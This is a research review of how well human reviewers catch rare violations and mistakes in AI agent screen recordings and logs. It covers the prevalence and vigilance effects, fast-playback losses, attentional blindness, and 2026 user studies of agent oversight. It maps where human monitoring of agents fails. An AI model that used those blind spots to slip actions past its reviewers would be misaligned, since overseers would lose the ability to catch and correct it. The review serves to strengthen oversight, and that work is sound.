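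Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses were key-press mistakes, since someone who has answered "no" hundreds of times in a row may press that key before thinking. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared in their own search task. Wolfe and colleagues then allowed corrections with the baggage images, but many misses remained. Hasty key presses probably explain the effect in easy searches, where people realize their mistake at once, but explain less of it in cluttered images.

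The baggage experiments suggest that rarity mostly shifts the threshold and leaves *d′* roughly unchanged. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that when targets were rare, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. This could also explain a disagreement in radiology. David Gur and colleagues found in 2003 that varying the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% did not significantly affect how well readers told them from normal ones. Their measure combined performance over all possible thresholds, so it wouldn't have detected a change in the threshold alone.

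A shift in radiologists' threshold for reporting cancer can still cause them to miss cancers. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped a set of mammograms, half with cancer, into a hospital's normal workload, where cancers are very rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the set, compared with about 12% when radiologists read the same set on its own. Expertise evidently doesn't stop people from missing more cancers when cancers are rare.

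Nearly all of this research used pictures. The study closest to reviewing text is a 2018 experiment by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock, in which people handled emails that included some attacks. People caught a smaller share of the attacks when they made up 1% of the emails than when they made up 5% or 20%. Similarly, Hong and colleagues suspect that listeners in their dictation study were less watchful because the software got only about 4% of words wrong, but they didn't vary the error rate to test this.

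The rarity of each kind of violation also matters. Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game about airport screening and found that players did very badly on the items that almost never appeared, even though other forbidden items turned up often. A session reviewer who regularly finds agents exceeding a budget could still overlook the first agent that copies a password.

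Planting a violation in half of the sessions makes human review easier to test, because it gives plenty of violations to count. Because of this effect, though, such a test will probably overstate the hit rate for ordinary work. In Wolfe's baggage task, the same people's miss rate was more than four times as high at 1% prevalence as at 50%.

### Time on task

Norman Mackworth began studying *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for rare events, because Britain's air force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines without missing them. In a test he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one every second. Twelve times each half hour, it made a double jump, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second. Over the remaining hour, the rate rose only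 slightly, to 28%.

Only 12 of the 1,800 steps (0.7%) were jumps, so Mackworth's observers faced both rare signals and monotony. Many later laboratory experiments have found a similar decline, often within the first half hour, but researchers disagree about its cause. Some of the decline comes from a rising threshold, as with rare targets, because people who have seen few signals come to expect few. In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that the apparent falls in *d′* might also be an artefact. In easy tasks, false alarm rates are often close to zero from the start, so they can't fall much further. If the threshold then rises, only the hit rate drops, and the calculated *d′* falls even if the observer's ability hasn't changed.

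Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani tried to separate the possible causes of missed signals in 2021 by varying how visible the signals were. Over the session, their 99 young adults raised their thresholds for reporting a signal and became somewhat worse at telling signals from non-signals. They also sometimes missed obvious signals, which suggests that their attention had lapsed altogether. Lowering the threshold would help with the first problem, but not with signals that a person never took in.

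It is less clear whether any of this happens in skilled work. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ran a randomized trial in the English breast screening programme, where two readers normally examine each woman's mammograms. In half of the batches, the second reader read the cases in reverse order, so that the two wouldn't both be tired when they reached the same case. Reversing the order made no difference to the number of cancers detected. In a later analysis of 360 readers and over a million women, the researchers found no vigilance decline. As readers worked through a batch, they sped up and raised fewer false alarms, and their hit rate did not change significantly.

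The mammogram data set is much larger than any laboratory study's and comes from real work with rare targets, which is a strong reason not to apply Mackworth's percentages to every job. But mammogram readers are specialists who examine still images at their own pace. Transcript reviewers also set their own pace, so their work is closer to reading mammograms in this respect. Someone watching a screen recording at a fixed speed can't delay the next event, which makes that task closer to Mackworth's clock test.

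### Do the losses add to those from speed?

No study seems to have varied speed, error rarity and time on task together while people checked spoken or written records. The experiments on fast speech used frequent errors and short sessions, while those on rarity and vigilance mostly used pictures or simple signals at ordinary speeds. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that adding the losses in detection from each gives the right total.

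The predicted combined loss also depends on how the two effects are added. If fast playback lowered *d′* by 0.3 for the reviewer with a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the hit rate would fall to 38% at the same false alarm rate. If rarity alone raised the threshold until the false alarm rate was 1%, the hit rate would fall to 25%. If both happened and neither affected the other, the theory predicts a hit rate of 16%. Subtracting both losses from 50% gives 13%, and multiplying the proportions gives 19%. The sizes of the two effects are invented, but the example shows that the combined loss could be serious without equaling the sum of the separate losses.

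The effects of rarity and speed may well influence each other, too. People who expect to find nothing stop looking sooner, as Wolfe's volunteers did, so reviewers can speed up when violations are rare, even if nobody asks them to. Some of the violations missed because of rarity would then also be missed because of speed, and adding the two losses together would count those misses twice.

Some evidence also suggests that a fast pace makes detection decline more over a long watch. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that *d′* fell over time when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with something held in memory. Later work puts the threshold for a fast pace at roughly 24 events a minute. Session reviewers meet the memory condition because they compare each action with a remembered instruction. If an agent takes 15 visible actions a minute, playing the recording at 2x raises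 the pace to 30, which would meet the speed condition too. However, a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 vigilance studies by Judi See and colleagues found that the pattern also depends on whether the signals are simple sensory ones or symbols such as letters and digits. An agent's actions are more complicated than either, so the figure of 24 is only a hint about where detection might start to suffer.

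## What is lost when a screen recording is played fast?

How fast a reviewer can play a screen recording depends on how long each important event stays visible and how much there is to read in it. People speak at a fairly even rate, so a playback speed that suits one minute of speech usually suits the next. But a screen can stay still for a minute while a page loads and then change completely in a single frame, so a limit in words per minute is of little use for screen recordings.

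Because activity in a screen recording is uneven, speeding through the idle parts can also save far more time than shortening the pauses in speech. Suppose a ten-minute recording contains nine minutes in which nothing changes and one minute of activity. Playing the idle part at 60x and the rest at normal speed takes 69 seconds (9 + 60), or 8.7x overall. Playing the whole recording at 8.7x takes equally long, but a dialog box that the agent had open for one second would be visible for 115 milliseconds.

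*CinemaGazer* (2011) applied the same idea to subtitled films. It played scenes without language very fast and slowed down for the subtitles, because people can follow pictures at much higher speeds than words. Software screens are harder to speed up than films because nearly everything on them is language. The main exception is a screen that hasn't changed since the reviewer last read it, which can be played fast.

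### How long an event stays in view

At 8x speed, a dialog that was open for one second is visible for 125 milliseconds, which is shorter than a typical fixation. The dialog can therefore open and close before a reviewer looking at another part of the screen has time to move their eyes to it.

Reading the dialog takes much longer than seeing it. At Brysbaert's average of 238 words per minute, a message of 40 words takes about ten seconds. If the screen shows a message of *W* words for *T* seconds, the highest speed at which an average reader could finish it is

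highest speed = *T* × (238 / 60) / *W*, or roughly 4*T* / *W*.

For 40 words on screen for ten seconds, this gives 1x. Agents don't wait for people to read, so the result is often below 1x. In the train booking, the payment page was visible for two seconds. If it held 40 words, a reviewer would have had to play the recording at a fifth of normal speed to read them all. In practice, the reviewer would have to pause, and playback speed would only determine whether they notice a reason to do so.

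### Frames that never reach the display

A video is a series of still pictures, and a display can show only so many of them per second. Many screen recordings have 30 frames per second and many displays refresh 60 times per second. At 2x, the player has 60 frames to show each second and the display can just keep up. At 8x it has 240, so it can show only one in four:

share of frames shown = display rate / (recording rate × playback speed), but never more than 1.

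If the player shows one of every four frames, evenly spaced, an event that lasts one frame has a 25% chance of appearing on the display, and one that lasts three frames has a 75% chance. An event that lasts four or more frames always appears.

| Playback speed | One-second dialog is visible for | Frames shown | Longest event that can vanish | Time a 40-word message must be on the original screen to be readable |
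|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1,000 ms | all | none | 10 s |
| 2x | 500 ms | all | none | 20 s |
| 4x | 250 ms | 1 in 2 | 1 frame (0.03 s) | 40 s |
| 8x | 125 ms | 1 in 4 | 3 frames (0.1 s) | 81 s |
| 16x | 63 ms | 1 in 8 | 7 frames (0.23 s) | 161 s |

Players differ in when they start dropping frames. The test player in *CAPQ-FAST* (2026), a study of how good fast video looks to viewers, shortens the time between frames at speeds up to 2x and also skips frames at speeds between 2x and 3x. Pausing often doesn't help a reviewer recover a skipped event, because they see nothing that would prompt them to pause.

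Few events on a screen last a tenth of a second or less, and people would struggle to make sense of those even at normal speed. For most reviews, the shorter time each event stays visible is a bigger problem than dropped frames.

Recordings made as a series of screenshots have gaps at any playback speed. If a program takes a screenshot every five seconds, a dialog that is open for one second has a 20% chance of appearing in a screenshot. If the program takes a screenshot after each action, the recording always leaves out anything that appears and disappears during an action, which might include the ticked box in the train booking.

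Even continuous video can leave out what the user did. *GIFdroid* (2021), which presents a tool for replaying bug reports from recordings, analyzes 600 screen recordings attached to bug reports for Android apps. Only 155 (25.8%) were made with the phone's option to mark each touch on the screen. In the others, viewers have to infer what the person tapped from the next screen. An agent that controls a browser through software may not leave a visible pointer either, in which case the transcript is a better record of its clicks than the video.

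Most of the 600 recordings also began two to seven steps before the bug. A developer who watches one knows that something will go wrong soon, whereas a session reviewer usually doesn't know whether or when a violation will occur. The analysis did not test how fast people could watch the recordings, so most of the evidence on speed has to come from other kinds of images.

### What people can take in at a glance

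People can recognize pictures they see only briefly. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* describes a 1976 experiment in which the psychologist Mary Potter showed people photographs one immediately after another, having told them what to look for, such as a picnic. They found the described scene more often than chance even when each picture lasted only 113 milliseconds.

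In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) showed people series of six or twelve pictures for 13 to 80 milliseconds each. Even at 13 milliseconds, people detected the described picture more often than chance. They did better with longer exposures, and when they were given the description before the pictures rather than after.

Maguire and Howe (2016), in *Failure to detect meaning in RSVP at 27 ms per picture*, disputed the result. They suspected that some pictures had plain areas that didn't fully erase the picture before them, so people had in effect seen the target for longer. When they used pictures that erased each other properly, they found no evidence that people could detect meaning at 27 milliseconds. The dispute matters more for theories of vision than for review, because even if people can recognize something in a single frame, which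 lasts 17 milliseconds at 60 hertz, they can do better than chance and still miss a great many targets.

People need somewhat longer to recognize written words. In *Subliminal Word Processing*, participants recognized 6% of single words shown for 17 milliseconds, 41% at 33, 84% at 67 and 90% at 100. At 8x, a one-second dialog would be visible for 125 milliseconds. A reviewer who happened to be looking at it would have time to recognize one word, such as "Delete", but not to find out what the agent was deleting.

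*Exploring website gist through rapid serial visual presentation* found that people could identify types of website, such as news or shopping sites, from an exposure no longer than one fixation, provided they had some extra time to process it. It also cites a finding by Geoffrey Loftus and colleagues that when nothing follows a picture, the lingering impression is equivalent to about 100 milliseconds of additional viewing. In fast playback, the next frame immediately replaces the last, so the reviewer doesn't get that extra time.

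Playing screenshots as a slide show has its own limits. *Previewing Video Data* reports an experiment in which people viewed still frames from videos at 1, 4, 8, 12 and 16 per second. Their ability to identify objects seemed to reach a limit between 8 and 12 frames per second, but their grasp of what the video was about didn't decline significantly. People can tolerate extreme speeds when they only need the gist. The *Fast Forward Study (Fall 02)*, by Barbara Wildemuth's group, tested 45 people at 32x, 64x, 128x and 256x, and the group later recommended 64x as a default for previewing videos. At that speed, the four-minute booking session takes under four seconds, and a viewer might gather that someone bought a train ticket.

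Training helps when people know exactly what they are looking for. Nakashima, Komori and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Characteristics of Radiologists' and Novices' Lesion Detection in Viewing Medical Images*, showed seven radiologists and 27 novices series of lung scans at 100 milliseconds per image. Half of the series had a small lesion in exactly one image. The radiologists' *d′* was 2.81 and the novices' was 1.86. With a threshold midway between the two bell curves, radiologists would have a hit rate of about 92% and a false alarm rate of about 8%, compared with 82% and 18% for novices. Novices, but not radiologists, missed more lesions when they appeared early in a series, just after the whole picture had started to move.

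This result is encouraging for a reviewer who wants to catch one familiar event, such as a permission request that always looks the same. Looking for "anything wrong" is probably harder. In a conference poster, *Conceptual Relatedness Fails as a Search Template Under High-Speed Presentation*, Kousa and Wyble (2026) tested whether people could search a rapid series for a relation in meaning instead of a named scene. As the title reports, they could not. A violation is also a relation, between an action and an instruction, so a reviewer probably can't spot most violations at a glance the way they can spot a picnic.

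### Missing what is in plain sight

Noticing one event can make people miss the next. In a typical experiment, letters appear one after another in the same place, and participants have to name the red one and say whether an X came after it. *Caffeine and attentional control* used such a task at 5.6 letters per second. Jane Raymond, Kimron Shapiro and Karen Arnell found that people often missed the X if it appeared about 180 to 450 milliseconds after the red letter. They named this effect the *attentional blink* in 1992. People who didn't have to name the red letter saw the X without trouble.

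The viewer's brain sets the length of the blink, so faster playback fits more of the session into it. At 8x, 180 to 450 milliseconds of viewing correspond to roughly 1.4 to 3.6 seconds of the session. A reviewer who notices an odd page and keeps watching is most at risk of missing what the agent did in those seconds. The experiments used letters that vanished at once, but if the second event leaves a lasting trace on the screen, such as a new file in a folder, the reviewer can still see it after the blink ends. Rewinding by a few seconds after every odd event would also help.

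*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a difference between two views when something interrupts the view at the moment of change. In 1997 Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark alternated a photograph with an altered copy, showing a blank screen for 80 milliseconds between them. People who knew to look for a change needed about 11 seconds on average to find it when it affected a minor part of the scene, and about 5 seconds when it affected something central. Without the blanks, they needed about one second, because the change drew their attention.

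Web pages often go blank briefly while they reload, and a ticked box may be unticked when the page returns. In a series of screenshots, the agent may also have scrolled between two captures, which moves everything on the page and makes one small change harder to notice. The experiment also suggests that a reviewer who suspects a change can find it more easily by lining up the two screenshots and flipping between them without a gap.

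People can also miss things that stay in view for seconds if they are busy with something else. This is called *inattentional blindness*. In its best-known demonstration, about half of the people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research. Between 25 and 75% of people typically miss an unexpected object that appears only for a moment during a difficult task. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard.

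Experts can also miss things in images from their own field. Trafton Drew and colleagues inserted a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules. Twenty of them didn't notice the gorilla, and 12 of those had looked straight at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

None of this involved fast playback, so the misses show how much people can overlook at normal speed. It is also unclear how often inattentional blindness causes errors in real work. Hults and colleagues found 14 articles on it in medicine and concluded that most of them don't clearly distinguish it from other kinds of oversight. Their definition requires the missed object to be completely unexpected. A radiologist who knows that a scan might contain other problems, or a reviewer who knows that a session might contain violations, is dividing their attention between several things they expect.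 Missing one of those is a different kind of failure and may have different remedies.

For a reviewer, the distinction matters mainly in deciding what to do about the misses. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little evidence that people with better attention or memory notice more unexpected objects. A company therefore probably can't solve the problem by hiring more attentive reviewers. Telling reviewers what to look for may help more. Hults and colleagues also describe a study in which neuroradiologists doing a routine reading of brain scans missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients known to have them. Radiologists who had been told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

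### Medical images at speed

Gastroenterologists regularly review long recordings in which almost nothing happens. In *capsule endoscopy*, a patient swallows a camera the size of a large pill, which takes pictures as it passes through the gut. According to *Training in Capsule Endoscopy*, a doctor then reviews 8 to 11 hours of footage with software that can play 5 to 40 images per second. If the camera takes two pictures per second, playback at 10 images per second is 5x speed, and the review still takes about two hours.

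Nakamura, Murino and colleagues (2012), in *PTU-229 The effect of frame rate and view mode on lesion detectability*, had three experts and three novices watch a short clip containing 60 images of abnormal blood vessels. The viewers pressed a counter each time they saw one and couldn't pause. On average, they counted 75% of the images at 10 images per second, 52% at 15 and 37% at 25. Experts did no better than novices. In a separate study that year, Zheng and colleagues also found that doctors detected fewer lesions at 25 images per second than at 15, and that experience made little difference.

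These percentages exaggerate the practical loss. The same abnormality usually appears in several images, and a doctor only has to notice it once. Some viewers at 25 images per second may also have seen an image but not pressed the counter in time. But the viewers knew there was only one kind of abnormality to find, which makes the task easier than ordinary review. The *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy* describes the loss from faster reading as small but measurable, and most experts therefore favour 10 images per second when the doctor views them one at a time. Even standard reading misses some lesions. It found 86.4% of 1,550 confirmed lesions in a study of 249 examinations covered by EMJ's *Capsule Endoscopy Review Times Cut With AI*.

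Nakamura and colleagues also tried showing two or four images side by side. The clip took just as long, but each image stayed on the screen longer. At 10 images per second, a single image is visible for 100 milliseconds, while a group of four is visible for 400. Averaged over the three speeds, viewers counted 24 images when the images appeared singly, 36 in pairs and 38 in fours. Screenshots of software hold more detail than pictures of the gut and would lose more when shrunk, but the result suggests that reviewers should try a grid of screenshots before a faster slide show.

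Radiologists are closer to session reviewers in one respect, because they decide where to save time. In a pilot experiment, five radiologists each reported on 12 abdominal scans at their usual pace and on 12 similar ones in half the time. They made 6 major misses in 60 cases at the usual pace (10 per 100) and 16 in 60 at double speed (27 per 100). Four of the five did worse when they hurried. The experiment doesn't give a hit rate, because the number of abnormalities present isn't known, but an increase this large in major misses would be serious in any kind of review.

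Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that two experienced radiologists, Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin, objected to conclusions of this kind. They pointed out that many of the studies involve few radiologists and few cases, and that someone who naturally reads fast isn't necessarily careless. A small analysis of past reports is consistent with their view. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports that radiologists had taken about as long over 27 CT reports that contained errors (25.8 minutes) as over reports that didn't (25.0 minutes). The result was similar for 30 X-rays.

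The two findings are compatible. Radiologists probably take longer over difficult scans and also make more errors on them, which would hide any harm from reading quickly in past reports. The experiment avoided this by assigning the pace. It also differed in making people work at twice *their own* normal speed. A company that sets a quota of sessions per hour does the same to its reviewers.

Showing images faster does less harm when viewers can also control them. In *Investigation of viewing procedures for interpretation of breast tomosynthesis image volumes*, readers viewed stacks of breast images at slow, medium and fast frame rates, and detection didn't differ significantly between the speeds. In some of the procedures, they could also scroll through the stack themselves.

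### Cameras on boats and shores

Footage from fishing boats, like recordings of agents, has long stretches of routine and occasional events that matter. The United States places observers on some Hawaiian longline boats to count the catch and record any protected animals, and has tested cameras as an alternative. In *Detection Accuracy in the Hawaiʻi Longline Electronic Monitoring Program*, Stahl and Carnes (2020) had three former observers review the video at 4x, 8x or 16x. When the reviewers noticed a catch, they slowed or paused the video to identify it. The table gives their total counts as a percentage of what the observer on board had recorded.

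| Speed | Fish kept | Animals discarded | Discarded animals, lowest and highest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 103% | 79% | 60% and 96% |
| 8x | 102% | 82% | 72% and 92% |
| 16x | 101% | 69% | 39% and 83% |

Even at 16x, reviewers counted as many kept fish as the observers did. These fish are large, and the crew takes time to handle them in front of the camera. Discarded animals are often visible only briefly, since the crew may shake them off the hook or cut the line before they reach the boat. In a screen recording, the kept fish would correspond to a progress bar that runs for a minute, and the discarded animals to a warning that the agent dismisses at once.

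The drop at 16x may not be due to speed alone. The contractor didn't finish all the planned reviews, so the speeds were tested on different trips, and the lowest figure comes from one reviewer watching a single trip. Stahl and Carnes warn that results may have varied more between reviewers and trips than between speeds. The percentages are also based on total counts, so a reviewer who missed one fish and counted another twice would score 100%. This makes the percentages upper estimates of the hit rate at best.

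At 4x, the slowest speed, one reviewer missed a leatherback turtle and another missed a dolphin, though both animals were clearly in the footage. Sensors on the boat had shown that the reel had stopped and the boat had slowed down, so the reviewers apparently assumed that the crew was untangling gear and skipped ahead, although their instructions forbade it. The crew had actually stopped fishing to deal with the animal. No reviewer missed a turtle or a marine mammal at 16x, but one missed an albatross that another reviewer had found at 4x.

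Stretches of a recording where the screen doesn't change can mislead a reviewer. When the screen stays still for a minute, a page may be loading, or the agent may be running commands in a window that the recording doesn't show. Shortening such a stretch is safe only if the reviewer has other evidence of what the agent was doing, such as the matching part of the transcript.

Fishery reviewers can work at 16x partly because the boats are slow. At 16x, a hook comes aboard about once per second. Above that, the player skips frames and some catches never appear. Where events are smaller and shorter, the limit is much lower. In *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of High Definition Cameras*, four trained observers looked for groups of dolphins in six videos filmed for an ecology study, at speeds from 1x to 4x. They made detection errors above 1.75x, and some felt dizzy after long periods above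 2x. A small ticked box in a screen recording is probably more like a dolphin surfacing briefly in a wide view of the sea than a tuna on a deck.

The right speed also depends on the question. *Optimising sampling of fish assemblages on intertidal reefs using remote underwater video* recommends watching at normal speed, or possibly 2x, to find out how many species visit a reef. Looking at the video once every 60 seconds is enough to estimate the average number of fish in view. Similarly, a reviewer could use occasional screenshots to estimate how much of a session an agent spent in its email program, but would need continuous coverage to find out whether the agent ever sent a message to the wrong person.

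Security staff have the same problem with surveillance video. Höferlin, Höferlin and Weiskopf (2011) proposed varying playback speed with the amount of information in the picture (*Information-based adaptive fast-forward for visual surveillance*). In a later test of ways to display fast surveillance video, skipping frames worked reasonably well for both identifying objects and following their movement. People and cars are large and move continuously, so a viewer can reconstruct what happened between two frames, but a checkbox changes with no movement before or after.

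### The speeds viewers choose

Many people choose not to watch fast when they have to describe what they saw. For *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (2017), online workers described every event in a video and marked when it began and ended. Videos played at 2x by default, and workers could slow them to normal speed or speed them up to 4x. The average speed was 1.91x, but the median was 1x. At least half of the viewing was therefore at normal speed or below, while a minority watched very fast.

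Reviewers may also underestimate how fast a recording is playing. In the experiments summarized in *From slow motion to time lapse*, viewers underestimated the speed of accelerated video clips. A reviewer who judges the speed by eye could therefore think a dialog was open for less time than it was.

Playing the video is only part of the work. The caption writers took a median of 1.46 times a video's length to describe it, and an average of 2.88 times. At the median rate, a ten-minute recording takes almost 15 minutes to describe.

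## How well do people find mistakes in real agent sessions?

In 2026, several research groups gave people an agent's work and counted how many mistakes they caught. Studies of lectures, medical scans and fishing videos offer less direct evidence of how well people would review such work. Participants caught between 39% and 68% of the wrong results, depending on the display, but none of the groups sped up the record.

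### Following a web agent's steps

The three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* used Magentic-UI, a program that lets a person watch and correct an agent as it works in a web browser. The program shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

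In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts.

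The participant whose pizza order went wrong had believed a log entry saying the agent had added three items, but the cart in the browser held only two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. These figures aren't hit rates, since a participant could notice an error and still fail to get it fixed. But they show that a reviewer who reads the log carefully can still be misled, because the log can be wrong.

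In the second study, participants looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was right. The researchers had made three kinds of summary by hand. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps. A *citation* summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions. The full log was always available.

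| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Time on wrong answers | Right answers accepted | Time on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7.1 min | 92% | 5.3 min |
| Citation | 52% | 4.9 min | 83% | 9.6 min |
| Specification | 65% | 9.0 min | 100% | 8.2 min |

The differences are less reliable than they look. The first column represents 9, 12 and 15 wrong answers out of 23, and each summary had different tasks, which may not have been equally hard. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict. The times include thinking aloud and typing reasons.

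When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart, which mostly shows the process, had the lowest catch rate. Someone can follow an agent's steps and agree with the plan without noticing that the agent carried out one of the steps badly.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked a specification to the full log and highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong, and a timer turned red after five minutes. The first two rows below show counts implied by the paper's percentages and average ratings.

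| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 4.5 min | 3.8 min |
| Average time when people missed a wrong answer | 4.2 min | 3.9 min |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface (*g* = −0.65, 95% CI −1.54 to 0.12), though this could be chance. Overall accuracy barely improved (*g* = 0.18), entirely because people rejected fewer right answers. They caught the same number of wrong answers as before. With 24 wrong answers per display, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more, so the new interface could still moderately help or hurt people's ability to catch wrong answers.

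The interface also made people more confident in the wrong answers they had accepted (*g* = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). The researchers suspect that the green ticks caused this. The specification showed a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's log recorded it as met, even if the log was wrong.

### Reopening the pages the agent used

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) got a similar result with a different display. Their software, also called HANSEL, picks out the web pages an agent relied on for its answer and reopens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters in place. In one of their examples, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches in Highland Park, a different city. HANSEL highlights the location on the page so that the reviewer can see the mistake and correct it.

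Fourteen people each checked eight finished runs, four of which had ended in a wrong answer. They used HANSEL for half the runs and a standard display with the agent's answer, links to its sources and the full log for the other half. They had five minutes per run and had to submit the right answer themselves, so noticing an error without correcting it counted as a failure.

On the runs they got right, participants took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the standard display. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases (68%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (61%) without it. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant. Their average confidence was 6.0 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.8 without. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly.

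A better display can evidently save reviewers time, and in both studies it made them more confident, but neither study shows that it helps them catch more mistakes. Both studies may also overstate how well people review recordings, because participants could use the live web and many of them redid the agent's task in their own browser. Redoing the task is a good check because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did, but someone reviewing last month's recording often can't do it because the prices have changed or the agent has already sent the email.

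### Programmers and hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. They worked alongside the agent instead of reviewing a record afterwards, but like reviewers, they had to notice mistakes in work that looked finished. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functionality.

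One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 hidden-defect tasks with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, they saw how their first three solutions had done, but their confidence barely changed. The listeners who checked dictated messages were similarly overconfident.

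The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The share also rose with self-described skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants also seemed to lose their alertness quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the general finding that people look less carefully once they stop expecting errors.

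### Did haste cause the misses?

Tasks in which participants fixed the hidden defect took 10.8 minutes on average, and tasks in which they didn't took 5.8. The longer time includes fixing the defect and testing the fix. If that took five minutes, participants spent the same time checking in both cases. The researchers didn't time checking and fixing separately or assign anyone a pace, so the difference doesn't show that people missed defects because they hurried.

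Two other results seem to support haste as a reason people miss defects. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they didn't. They may have read and thought more when they fixed it, or they may have been waiting for the agent to rewrite the code. The 16 people who fixed one hidden defect but missed the other also said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they fixed, by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, but finding a defect might itself make people feel thorough.

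The researchers also traced how far each participant got.

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made extra checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Haste is a natural explanation for the first row. It may also explain some of the 23 tasks with generic checks, since a person with more time might have thought of a better test. But another five minutes of rerunning the same example would not have helped, and in five tasks the evidence was already on the screen. The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, while the share of tasks with extra checks stayed at about 92%. By then, participants aimed their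 checks better and understood the results better, perhaps because they had practised.

The last study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* offers a cleaner comparison, because timing ended when people gave their verdict and they didn't have to fix anything. People spent about as long on the wrong answers they missed as on those they caught. With the standard display, they spent 4.2 minutes on those they missed and 4.5 on those they caught, and with the new interface, 3.9 and 3.8. The five-minute timer limited how much these times could differ, so twenty minutes of review might still have helped.

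Rushing probably caused some of the programmers' misses, but the gap between 10.8 and 5.8 minutes is weak evidence of that. What people checked seems to have mattered more than how long they spent. Speed could still cause misses, because everyone in these studies had enough time to look at the work at least once, and a reviewer at 4x might not.

### How long careful labelling takes

People who label agent sessions for research datasets are probably the closest thing to reviewers for whom accuracy matters more than speed. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, collected 850 screen recordings, 166 hours in total, to test how well AI models judge computer work. People, not agents, carried out the tasks. The average recording lasts about 12 minutes, and a typical one has around 120 steps. The contractor that made the recordings reported how long its staff spent reviewing them:

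| Review pass | Time per recording | Compared with the recording's length |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 1 h 42 min | 8.7 times |
| Review of the type of mistake | 15 min | 1.3 times |
| Second-stage review | 1 h 12 min | 6.1 times |

Even the shortest pass took longer than playing the recording at normal speed. In that pass, reviewers compared each recording with the instruction for a closely related task, which the recording was meant to violate. In one recording, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it as requested. The reviewers presumably knew there was a mismatch to find, which should have made the work quicker.

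The two longer passes may have included other work, such as correcting instructions, so their times may not reflect checking alone. Even after this effort, the researchers couldn't resolve the reviewers' concerns about 327 of the 850 recordings, so they dropped those as examples of success.

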